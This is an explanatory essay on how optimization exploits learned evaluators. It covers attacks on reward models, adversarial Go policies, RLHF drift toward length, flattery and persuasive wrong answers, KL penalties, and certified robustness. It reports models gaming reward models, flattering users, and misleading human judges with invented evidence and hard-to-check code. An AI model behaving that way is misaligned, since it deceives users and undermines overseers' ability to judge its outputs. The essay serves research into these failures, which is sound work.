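The training run found more because it could change more of the answer. Suppose the Qwen evaluator gives the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The solution's score is the lowest of these, 0.1, and extra tokens can raise it only if they make the evaluator misjudge the bad step. A policy can leave the bad step out. If it writes only one sentence that makes no mathematical claim, the evaluator finds no mistake and gives that step full marks. The Skywork evaluators use the last step's score, so the attack could add its tokens to the step that set the score. This can't fully explain the attack's success, because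 the same attack mostly failed on the larger Skywork evaluator.

The attack on the Qwen evaluator also seems to have been a poor search. On the eight solutions it was optimizing, the average score was 0.658 without any extra tokens and 0.437 with 100 of them, so adding nothing would have worked better. The attack's failure is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator was robust. A simpler test had already hinted at the weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question but kept the solution, the Qwen evaluator's score fell by only 0.07 on average, so the score depended little on whether the solution addressed the question. A person might have found the flaw in one try by submitting a nearly empty answer.

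Against the small Skywork evaluator, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of its score gain came from style, the researchers had its solutions to the 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy scored 0.641, and the trained policy's rephrased solutions scored 0.472. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% may not come from better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems never rose above 4%. However, a solution can improve and still end in the wrong answer.

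These experiments are small. With eight solutions, changes like those for the 7-billion-parameter evaluators could easily be due to chance, but a jump from 0.305 to 0.924 is very unlikely to be. The policy was also too weak to solve more than a few of the problems, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy might have learned to solve more problems instead, at least for a while.

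### An attack that beat millions of practice games

Go is the opposite case. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo's neural network estimates each player's chance of winning from a position, so it is also an evaluator. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the search mentioned earlier, which found a serious error in that network.

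KataGo had learned from about 57 million games against itself, while the attacker reached its 97% win rate after about 1 million games. Training the attacker took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and an earlier checkpoint that had used 7.6% already won 94% of its games.

The attacker's network started with random weights and learned by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with weak early versions. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and get back the moves KataGo was likely to play, but it had no access to KataGo's weights. The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker.

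The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker played badly enough to lose to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

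KataGo's practice games allowed the same moves as the attack, so they could in principle have included the trick. The likely reason they didn't is that KataGo always played against a copy of itself. If both copies rate a ring of stones as safe, neither tries to capture it, so the ring survives and the result of the game seems to confirm that it was safe. An attacker that starts with random weights doesn't start with this error, and it wins whenever it happens to exploit the mistake.

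But the attacker was trained only to win, not to look for errors. RLHF with a fixed reward model is more like this attack than like KataGo's practice games, because the policy is also optimized against a network that doesn't change in response. The Go result therefore doesn't show that ordinary optimization against a fixed evaluator would miss such errors.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the repaired program never lost to the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker could still beat it, as with the broken image defences. The new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman. Another attacker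 used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. With 6% of KataGo's computing power, this attacker won 91% of games against a version that used 512 search steps.

Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but the last attacker, trained against this final version, won 42% of games at 65,536 search steps. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the final KataGo's computing power, won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096, so the training did give some protection. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Nearly all the attacks were variations on the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo didn't learn a defence that covered them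 all.

In their third attempt, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small patches, and this might have made large rings hard to recognize. They instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 search steps. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play, in which a program trains against a copy of itself, causes the weakness, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. In 2026, KataGo's developers announced that its main training run would switch to transformers. If Tseng and colleagues are right about the cause, that change alone won't remove the weakness.

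### An attacker paid for disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues compared a deliberate search with RLHF more directly. Both searches began with the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot, wrote whole answers and used only scores, and a standard training run of either kind took about 12 hours on 16 graphics processors. The main difference was the reward. RLHF maximized the score S₁ from the reward model under attack. The attacker also received the score S₂ from a second reward model, and its reward was

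S₁ − λS₂ if S₁ was above the base policy's average for that prompt, and S₁ − C otherwise.

The researchers tried values of λ between 8 and 12. The constant C is meant to ensure that the second case always gives a lower reward than the first.

If the two models score on the same scale, each score is the answer's true value R plus that model's error, so S₁ = R + E₁ and S₂ = R + E₂. With λ = 1, the true value cancels and the attacker maximizes E₁ − E₂, which can be large for good answers too. With λ = 10, the reward is −9R + E₁ − 10E₂, which favours bad answers. It also favours answers that the second model underrates, so some of the answers the attacker finds may be better than S₂ suggests.

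Suppose the base policy's average score is 0 and the attacker can write three answers:

| Answer | R | S₁ | S₂ | S₁ − S₂ | S₁ − 10S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, but the models disagree about it | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Bad, and the first model overrates it | −2 | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Terrible, and both models agree | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 36 |

RLHF and an attacker with λ = 1 would both return the good answer, which has the highest S₁. An attacker with λ = 10 and no minimum for S₁ would return the terrible answer, which the first model correctly scores low. With a minimum of 0, the same attacker would return the bad answer that the first model overrates.

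The measured results are consistent with this. In the experiment where a larger model supplied the true values, the researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer scored above average with the target model but had an exceptionally low true value. The full attack succeeded on 93% of training prompts. The success rate fell to 16% with λ = 1, and to zero without the minimum for S₁.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models. For comparison, they ran ordinary RLHF for three times as many steps as gave the best results and used its answers as attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred one answer and human judges preferred the other:

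| Reward model | Ordinary RLHF, run too long | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

The judges saw only about 50 pairs per method, but the gaps are too large to be chance. The success rates depend on the judge, though. Llama 405B, a language model that also served as a judge, counted only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successes, perhaps because some of them fooled it too.

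In the experiment with a larger model as the source of true values, the overtrained policy often still wrote good answers with minor faults, such as too much formatting. The attacker found stranger errors. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the Llama-Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the Nemotron model to answers without punctuation. The attack can't find errors that both reward models share, because it rewards the attacker for answers on which the two disagree.

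### Reach, feedback and aim

A search can only find errors in answers it can produce. The attack on the Qwen evaluator could add strings of tokens that no chatbot would write, but it couldn't delete a line. The empty sentence was probably also close to what the policy already wrote, since chatbots often begin a solution with one and the policy only had to stop there. An attack that writes whole answers and starts from the same policy would therefore be a better way to forecast what training will find.

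How easily a search finds an error within its reach depends on the feedback it gets. More detailed feedback isn't always better. For example, the Qwen evaluator's gradients didn't help the attack, while plain scores were enough for the policy. Feedback can also hide an error, as KataGo's practice games probably did by treating the rings as safe.

Aiming at errors matters most when good answers outscore the bad ones, as they did in the medicine example but not in the case of the empty sentence. The attacker that Bukharin and colleagues trained only needed answers that scored above average, so it could find bad answers that a maximizer would pass over. This probably explains part of its lead over RLHF.

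A developer could separate the two cases by running the attack twice from the same policy, once with the second reward model and once without it. Training can reach any error that turns up without the second model. Errors that turn up only with it are still worth attention, because in the hardening experiments described earlier, retraining a reward model on such answers let RLHF run longer before it did harm. Some of the errors that only an attacker finds must therefore share causes with the errors that training finds later.

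## Why does training on human feedback find fluent exploits rather than gibberish?

Attacks on reward models have found gibberish and unpunctuated answers that score highly. RLHF has mostly found fluent exploits, which read as ordinary language but are too long, flatter the user, or argue well for something false. Reward models do overrate some gibberish, so the explanation has to be how RLHF searches for high-scoring answers.

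### Long, flattering and persuasive answers

Answer length is the best-measured example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with RLHF on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate length from other improvements, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after training within each bin. The overall score rose by 0.82 points, but the average rise within a bin was only 0.02, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. Length explained about three-quarters of the gain on a set of dialogues and about half on technical questions.

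They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the chatbot only for getting close to a target length. Simulated raters preferred its WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary RLHF. On the dialogues, the figures were 64% and 63%. The simulated raters were language models and may have favoured long answers themselves. Longer answers can also be more informative, so some of the gain may be real.

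Flattery starts with the raters' preferences. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in one of Anthropic's datasets were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, and the new version approved of nearly anything users said. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on RLHF, summarizes OpenAI's explanation that a newly added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the main rewards. Lambert also lists needless apology among the habits of early over-optimized chatbots, along with hedging and stock phrases such as "Certainly!". He doesn't measure how common the apologies were, so the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for length.

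The most worrying fluent exploit is a wrong answer that convinces people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for it. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct, during which they could run it on their own tests.

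| Training signal | Change in how often people approved | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages: reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages: reward model trained on votes from a public chatbot site | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: pass the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got right. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests, and the wrong programs often passed them all. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's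 tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the students wrote.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting, emojis and certain short word sequences as the usual exploits. Human voters reward them too. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. That version wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis and came second. Lambert reports that the version Meta actually released ranked far lower when the site later added it.

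### Training reinforces only what the policy writes

RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned to write ordinary text, so the model gives nearly all of its probability to readable answers. Training uses only the answers that the model writes, so it can't reinforce gibberish that the model never writes.

Suppose the base policy uses a certain stock phrase in 0.1% of its answers. Suppose also that the reward model gives a very high score to a 30-token string of nonsense, and that the base policy gives each token in it a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. That is about six times the probability of picking the token at random from a vocabulary of 128,000. In a run with 100,000 scored answers, the phrase appears about 100 times. The string has a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³⁰, so it will almost certainly never appear.

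Training can also reach a rare answer in steps, starting from a single odd token that appears by chance. But the policy would reach that answer only if most of the tokens added along the way also raised the score.

### What it costs to leave the base policy

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β is the penalty weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations often estimate the penalty token by token, as β times the token's log-probability under the new policy minus its log-probability under the base policy.

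Suppose the new policy puts all of its probability on a group of answers that had a total probability of p under the base policy. The cheapest way to do this keeps the answers' relative frequencies and multiplies each one's probability by 1/p. The log of the ratio between new and old probability is then −ln p for every answer, so the KL divergence is

−ln p nats.

Using the stock phrase every time therefore adds −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats, to the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. The text after the phrase adds nothing if the policy continues as the base policy would have done. The nonsense string adds 10 nats for each of its 30 tokens, or 300 nats in total. With β = 0.02, the phrase is worth using every time if it raises the score by more than 0.14 points, while the string has to raise it by more than 6 points.

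The formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(S/β) and rescales, shows how sharp these thresholds are. If all other answers have the same score, the ideal policy uses each exploit this often:

| Advantage in score | Stock phrase | Nonsense string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | almost never |
| 0.2 | 96% | almost never |
| 5.9 | nearly always | 0.7% |
| 6.1 | nearly always | 99.3% |

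Even if a reward model overrated the nonsense string by 5 points and the phrase by only 0.2, training would still lead the language model to produce the phrase.

Singhal and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.04, which doubles both thresholds. Their WebGPT run raised the score by 0.82 points. If the trained policy did better than the base policy after subtracting the penalty, it moved at most 0.82/0.04, or about 20 nats, from the base policy. This is enough for several stock phrases or a strong preference for long answers, but for only two tokens of the nonsense string. Tripling the weight to 0.12 shortened the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the score also rose much less.

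How strongly the penalty discourages gibberish depends on the kind of gibberish and on the scale of the reward model's scores. If a million different nonsense strings worked equally well, the policy could spread itself over all of them, but this would reduce the penalty by only ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 of the 300 nats. Repetition reduces it far more. Once a language model has written the same word several times, it usually gives a high probability to writing it again, so a policy that repeats one word for a whole page is penalized mainly for the first few repetitions. Lambert's example of an over-optimized chatbot writes "Javascript" over and over. If a reward model's scores are all multiplied by ten, the same penalty weight becomes ten times weaker relative to them.

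Flattery incurs a small KL penalty because chatbots already flatter people sometimes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training against a KL penalty makes agreement with a user's false belief more common exactly when e^(S/β) is higher on average for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user. Suppose the base policy agrees 20% of the time. Every correction scores 1, while nine-tenths of the agreeing answers score 0.5 and the rest, which are more charming, score 2. The average agreeing answer scores 0.65, less than the average correction. With β = 1, training reduces agreement from 20% to 17%. With β = 0.2, it raises agreement to 79%. The charming answers make up 2% of the base policy's output, so the KL penalty for giving only those answers is 0.2 × ln(1/0.02), or 0.78 points, which is less than their 1-point lead over corrections.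 A developer who tested only the average score, or tried only a short run, would expect training to reduce flattery.

The effect also depends on how often the base policy agrees with false beliefs. If it almost never does, training has few such answers to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues measured the scores of real reward models and report that higher scores for agreement were common, and that these scores predicted the direction in which behaviour changed.

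### An experiment with scrambled tokens

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, comes close to testing what happens without these restraints. They used Llama 3.1 8B as the policy and set the weight of the KL penalty to zero. Before training, they drew up a random scramble of the vocabulary that always replaced a given token with the same other token. In training, the policy wrote an answer, the scramble turned it into nonsense, and the reward model scored the nonsense. The algorithm then used that score to adjust the probabilities of the policy's original tokens.

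The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, which had ranked first on a leading benchmark. The researchers tested the policy on 100 prompts with eight answers each, and compared its scores with those of answers by GPT-5:

| Text | Average score | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled answers before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
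| Scrambled answers after training | +43.78 | 100% |

Asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the trained policy gave a scrambled answer that repeated programming terms such as "Concat" between fragments of several languages. The reward model gave this answer 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. The method also worked against a second reward model built on Qwen, with 93% of the scrambled answers scoring higher than GPT-5's.

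Random tokens scored badly, so the reward model doesn't overrate everything unfamiliar. It overrates particular kinds of gibberish, and training on scores alone found them in a run that used standard methods. Ordinary RLHF must therefore lack such gibberish for some reason other than reward models always scoring it low or reinforcement learning being too weak to find it.

The scramble removed the advantage of a fluent start. The policy still began by writing good sentences, but the reward model received nonsense from the first step, so training had no readable answers nearby to reinforce. The policy could in principle have learned to write text that the scramble turns into English, but only by learning a code for the whole vocabulary.

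The experiment doesn't show whether the starting point or the penalty does more to keep ordinary RLHF fluent, because Zhang and colleagues changed both at once. A run with neither the scramble nor the penalty would show whether a fluent start is enough. We would learn less from adding the penalty to the scrambled run, because the penalty would keep the policy close to the sentences it wrote before the scramble, whether or not the reward model received readable text.

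We can estimate whether a normal penalty would have ruled out this gibberish if an ordinary policy had to write it directly. The trained answers scored about 26 points above GPT-5's. At β = 0.02, that advantage would offset the penalty for a divergence of 26/0.02, or about 1,300 nats. Over the maximum answer length of 2,048 tokens, that is about 0.6 nats per token, compared with 10 in the nonsense string above. Only very repetitive gibberish would average so few nats per token. The penalty would probably have prevented these answers, but this isn't certain because they were very repetitive.

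Moving from good answers to gibberish may also require passing through lower scores. In a second version of the experiment, the policy and the reward model had different vocabularies, which scrambled the text in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues found that the first 1,792 tokens of the finished answers scored about 7, well below GPT-5's average of 17.48, while all 2,048 tokens scored above 30. If ordinary training started with good answers and replaced them with this scrambled text a piece at a time, the score would probably fall for most of the way.

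Starting from a fluent model doesn't always prevent gibberish, though. The attacking policy that Bukharin and colleagues trained also began as an ordinary chatbot, and it learned to write gibberish against one reward model. But its reward rose steeply when a second reward model gave the answer a low score, so it gained far more from bad text than an ordinary policy would. A KL penalty of normal size would also have had much less effect against rewards that large.

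### Unreadable text in other training runs

Some earlier language models did drift into odd text. Wen and colleagues cite a model from 2017 that learned to write barely readable summaries because its reward was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, mention a 2022 experiment in which models learned to repeat a single token when their reward came from a classifier of emotional tone.

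The KL penalty became a standard remedy. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces it to Jaques and colleagues (2019), who kept the trained model close to a copy of the initial one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the usual reason, that the penalty helps keep a policy from drifting into unnatural language that the reward model scores highly. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes adding one as common practice. These papers don't show how much of the improvement is due to the penalty, because reward models and base policies also got better in those years.

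Singhal and colleagues tested the penalty directly by running their length-only training with and without it. Without the penalty, dialogue answers grew to 163 tokens instead of 98, and simulated raters preferred them to the starting model's answers only 51% of the time instead of 64%. On WebGPT, the preference rates were 53% without the penalty and 56% with it, and on technical questions there was almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive, abnormal answers. The reward in this test depended only on length, so nonsense would have scored as high as a good answer of the same length, whereas a reward model usually gives nonsense a low score.

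The question has come up again with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the reward depends on whether the final answer is right and nobody scores the reasoning that the policy writes first. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) this way on school arithmetic and compared them with copies trained to imitate worked solutions. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they gave other language models a growing portion of it, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it led to. The reasoning of the Llama and Gemma models was clearly harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, but there was almost no difference for the Qwen model.

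The researchers' explanation is that the Qwen model could already solve about 60% of the problems, so training mostly had to bring out what it knew. The other two models could solve very few and had to find new ways of working, which changed their language as a side effect. Larger models show stronger forms of this change. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and penalizing this made the reasoning more readable but the model less accurate. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning with phrases such as "Ear illusions".

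These results show that a model can start out fluent and become hard to read, but not that an evaluator gave gibberish a high score, because the evaluator never scored the reasoning. The experiment also compared reinforcement learning with imitation, rather than comparing runs with and without a KL penalty.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a case in which an automatic evaluator overrated unreadable text. M-Thinker, a model meant to reason in the user's language, answered a mathematics question written in Thai with an unreadable mixture of English and Chinese. It got the right answer, and a language detector rated the response as Thai with over 99.9999% confidence. A detector that checks only the language doesn't penalize unreadability as a good reward model would, so a KL penalty should matter most when the evaluator measures something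 narrow.

It is unclear whether recent RLHF against a good reward model would drift into gibberish without a KL penalty. Drift is less likely because the policy starts out fluent and the reward model gives most nonsense low scores, but a longer run gives the policy more chances to find nonsense that scores well.

### Which kind does more harm?

Fluent exploits often do users little harm, whereas a chatbot that answers every question with gibberish is useless. A long answer with too many headings may still be correct, and some readers prefer it. Lambert argues that critics were too quick to dismiss early RLHF as a change of style, since a clear layout makes the same facts easier to use.

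A developer notices at once when a model produces gibberish, and doesn't release it. Wen and colleagues argue that this makes exploits people can recognize less harmful, while persuasive wrong answers may fool a developer who spot-checks them as well as everyone else. The GPT-4o update that flattered users passed OpenAI's checks in a similar way. Its benchmark results looked good and test users preferred it. Some expert testers said that it "felt off", but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

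Persuasive errors also weaken the usual fix of retraining the reward model on new human labels. Suppose three people judge each wrong answer and the majority decides. Before training, in the first row of the table of Wen and colleagues' results, each person accepts a wrong answer with a probability of 41%. The majority then accepts 37% of wrong answers, so extra raters help a little. After training, the probability is 65% and the majority accepts 72%, so adding raters makes the labels worse, and retraining on them would teach the reward model to prefer the persuasive errors. This calculation assumes that all wrong answers are equally convincing and that raters are independent, which real raters aren't, but it shows why the change from 41% to 65% matters more than its size suggests. By contrast, people would reject nearly all gibberish, so a few hundred labelled examples might be enough to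 correct the reward model.

The people in the experiment had only a few minutes each, and experts with more time would have caught more errors. The result also doesn't mean that reinforcement learning always makes models misleading. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

How bad an exploit is therefore depends on who checks the output. If people read the answers, persuasive errors are worse than extra length or emojis, which do little harm. If a program passes the highest-scoring option straight to another program and nobody reads it, gibberish can also go unnoticed, and it may do more damage than a fluent answer, which is likely to contain at least something useful.

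## Do guarantees against small perturbations say anything about unlimited plan search?

A mathematical guarantee can prove that an evaluator has no errors on a limited set of inputs, which a failed attack can't do. Such guarantees exist for image classifiers and cover small changes to a given picture. Plan search generates and ranks whole courses of action, such as ways to reorganize a hospital, and it doesn't have to start from any given plan. These guarantees therefore cover almost none of the options it considers. The closest equivalent for plans is a limit on how much the search can raise the probability of any option.

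### A known picture and a fixed distance

A norm-bounded threat model assumes that an attacker receives an input and may change it only within a fixed distance, measured by a norm. For pictures, the norm can be the largest change to any one pixel value, the number of changed pixels, or the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The panda attack limited the change to each pixel value.

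Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers that used these small-perturbation rules. To count a classifier's errors, researchers need the right label for every altered picture, and people can't look at millions of them. If a tiny change can't turn a panda into anything else, the altered picture keeps the original's label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions to it would work more widely. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions were mostly optimized for the toy measure and didn't seem to work under other rules.

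If x₀ is the original input and x the altered one, the evaluator's error changes by

E(x) − E(x₀) = [S(x) − S(x₀)] − [R(x) − R(x₀)].

Someone has labelled x₀, so its error E(x₀) is known. The change from x₀ to x is small, so the true value R should stay the same. If a proof also shows that the score S can't change much within the allowed distance, the error at x can't be much larger than the error at x₀.

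### What a smoothing certificate promises

Randomized smoothing provides such a proof for any classifier, however large. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, many times over, and let the classifier label each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Suppose that label, A, has probability p_A, and no other label has a probability above p_B. Then the smoothed classifier returns A for every picture within a straight-line distance of

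r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get label A, r is 0.64.

The proof considers the classifier that would lose label A soonest as the picture moves and its cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all classifiers that give label A to a share p_A of the original cloud, this one has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original picture, so the cloud has to move that far before half of it crosses. Every other classifier with the same p_A keeps its majority for A at least that far. Ford and colleagues used the same distance to predict the nearest error from a classifier's error rate on noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger distance from the probabilities alone, because the flat-boundary classifier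 would fail just beyond r.

The certificate guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's label stays the same within r. It doesn't guarantee that the label is right, that the original classifier is equally stable, or anything about pictures farther away. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because a program estimates p_A by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get label A and the developer accepts a 0.1% risk of error, the sample shows only that p_A is at least 0.99993, so the certified r can't exceed about 3.8σ.

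On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct label for 49% of test photographs at a distance of 0.5 and for 12% at a distance of 3. A distance of 1 is enough to change a single pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. The larger certificates needed more noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 67% to 44%. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that a 2022 method, DensePure, certified 77.8% at 0.5 and 54.6% at 1.5. (It gives these distances as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, which is probably a slip.)

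### When a small change alters the right answer

The guarantee is useful only if R stays the same within the certified distance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used a classifier proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly, even if an attacker changed every pixel value by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

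They searched for changes within this limit that turned one digit into another. A program made 100 such pictures, one of the researchers made 50 by hand, and forty people labelled them. On the program's pictures, the classifier still gave the original digit 96% of the time, as the proof implied, but it agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the classifier had learned to ignore changes that mattered. On the program's pictures that people labelled as a different digit from the original, an ordinary undefended classifier agreed with them 51% of the time, while the hardened classifiers in the main comparison did so 8% to 27% of the time.

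A smaller limit doesn't solve the problem, because distance between pictures doesn't match what people see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel barely changes it for a person but is a large change in any of the usual norms. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change no larger than some random noise that hardly anyone would notice. A classifier that ignores every change of that size misses the pineapple, but one that reacts to the pineapple may also react to noise.

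A better distance would always put two inputs with the same right label closer together than two with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given the distance and one correctly labelled example from each class, anyone could give any new input its right label by finding the nearest example.

Text has the same difficulty. Changing "take one tablet" to "take ten tablets" alters only two words, while rewording the whole answer may leave the advice unchanged. A reward model trained to ignore all small edits would give both doses the same score.

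### Attackers who don't stay close

Few real attackers would accept the norm-bounded rules. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit, and looked for a realistic example of each:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can notice | They found no convincing case |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed to avoid a copyright detector |
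| Any input that looks ordinary | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition and guards |
| Any input with the necessary content | Spam, or a malicious program that must still work |
| Anything at all | An object held up to a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than altering a few pixels. Even an attacker who has to preserve an input's content can easily leave the certified region. Gilmer and colleagues took the best available MNIST defence, designed for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, and altered only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change. The defence misclassified every picture. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, in a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the classifier.

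An attacker can also submit unaltered photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs makes this easier. The smoothed classifier with the largest certificates mislabels 56% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and a certificate for one of those guarantees only that small perturbations won't change the wrong label.

### Why plans have no safe neighbourhood

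Plan search is closest to the last row of the table. Suppose a hospital asks a planning system to shorten its waiting list, and the evaluator predicts how many people will be on the list in a year. One plan is to hire two nurses. A certificate might show that this plan's score hardly changes if the nurses start a week later. It wouldn't cover a plan to remove from the list everyone who misses a phone call, which might get a much better score.

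All three parts of the earlier argument fail for unlimited plan search. Nobody has established the true value of a nearby plan, so there is no x₀ with a known error. People don't agree on how to measure distance between plans, and a small difference in wording can separate a good plan from a harmful one. The search also isn't restricted to plans near any particular one.

A developer could use a neural network to turn each plan into a list of numbers and measure distances between the lists. Smoothing would then work mathematically, but its limits loosen quickly with distance. For an evaluator that gives scores between 0 and 1 and averages them over noise, Cohen and colleagues mention that Φ⁻¹ of the average changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance. A plan at distance σ from one that scores 0.5 can score at most 0.84, but a plan at distance 3σ can score 0.999, so beyond a few σ the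 certificate allows practically any score. The network's distances would also have to match the plans' real merits, and by the argument about labels, distances that did so perfectly would make the evaluator unnecessary.

### Searches without a distance limit

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran an unlimited search over pictures. Their evolutionary algorithm changed pictures at random and, for each label, kept the one the network classified with the highest confidence. They were optimizing, not attacking, and had hoped to get recognizable pictures.

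Against a classifier of handwritten digits, the search took fewer than 50 generations to produce pictures that looked nothing like digits but received at least 99.99% confidence. Changing pixels independently worked less well against AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 21.6%, although 45 labels had a picture that received at least 99% confidence. When the algorithm instead evolved small networks that draw regular patterns, the median confidence was 88.1% after 5,000 generations. Many of the pictures showed a feature of the labelled object but not the object itself. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had orange on blue.

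Their main explanation is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible pictures into regions, and most of those pictures look like nothing in its training data. A picture can lie deep inside the region for "starfish" and still be far from every photograph of a starfish. A certificate around each photograph would leave nearly all of that region uncovered.

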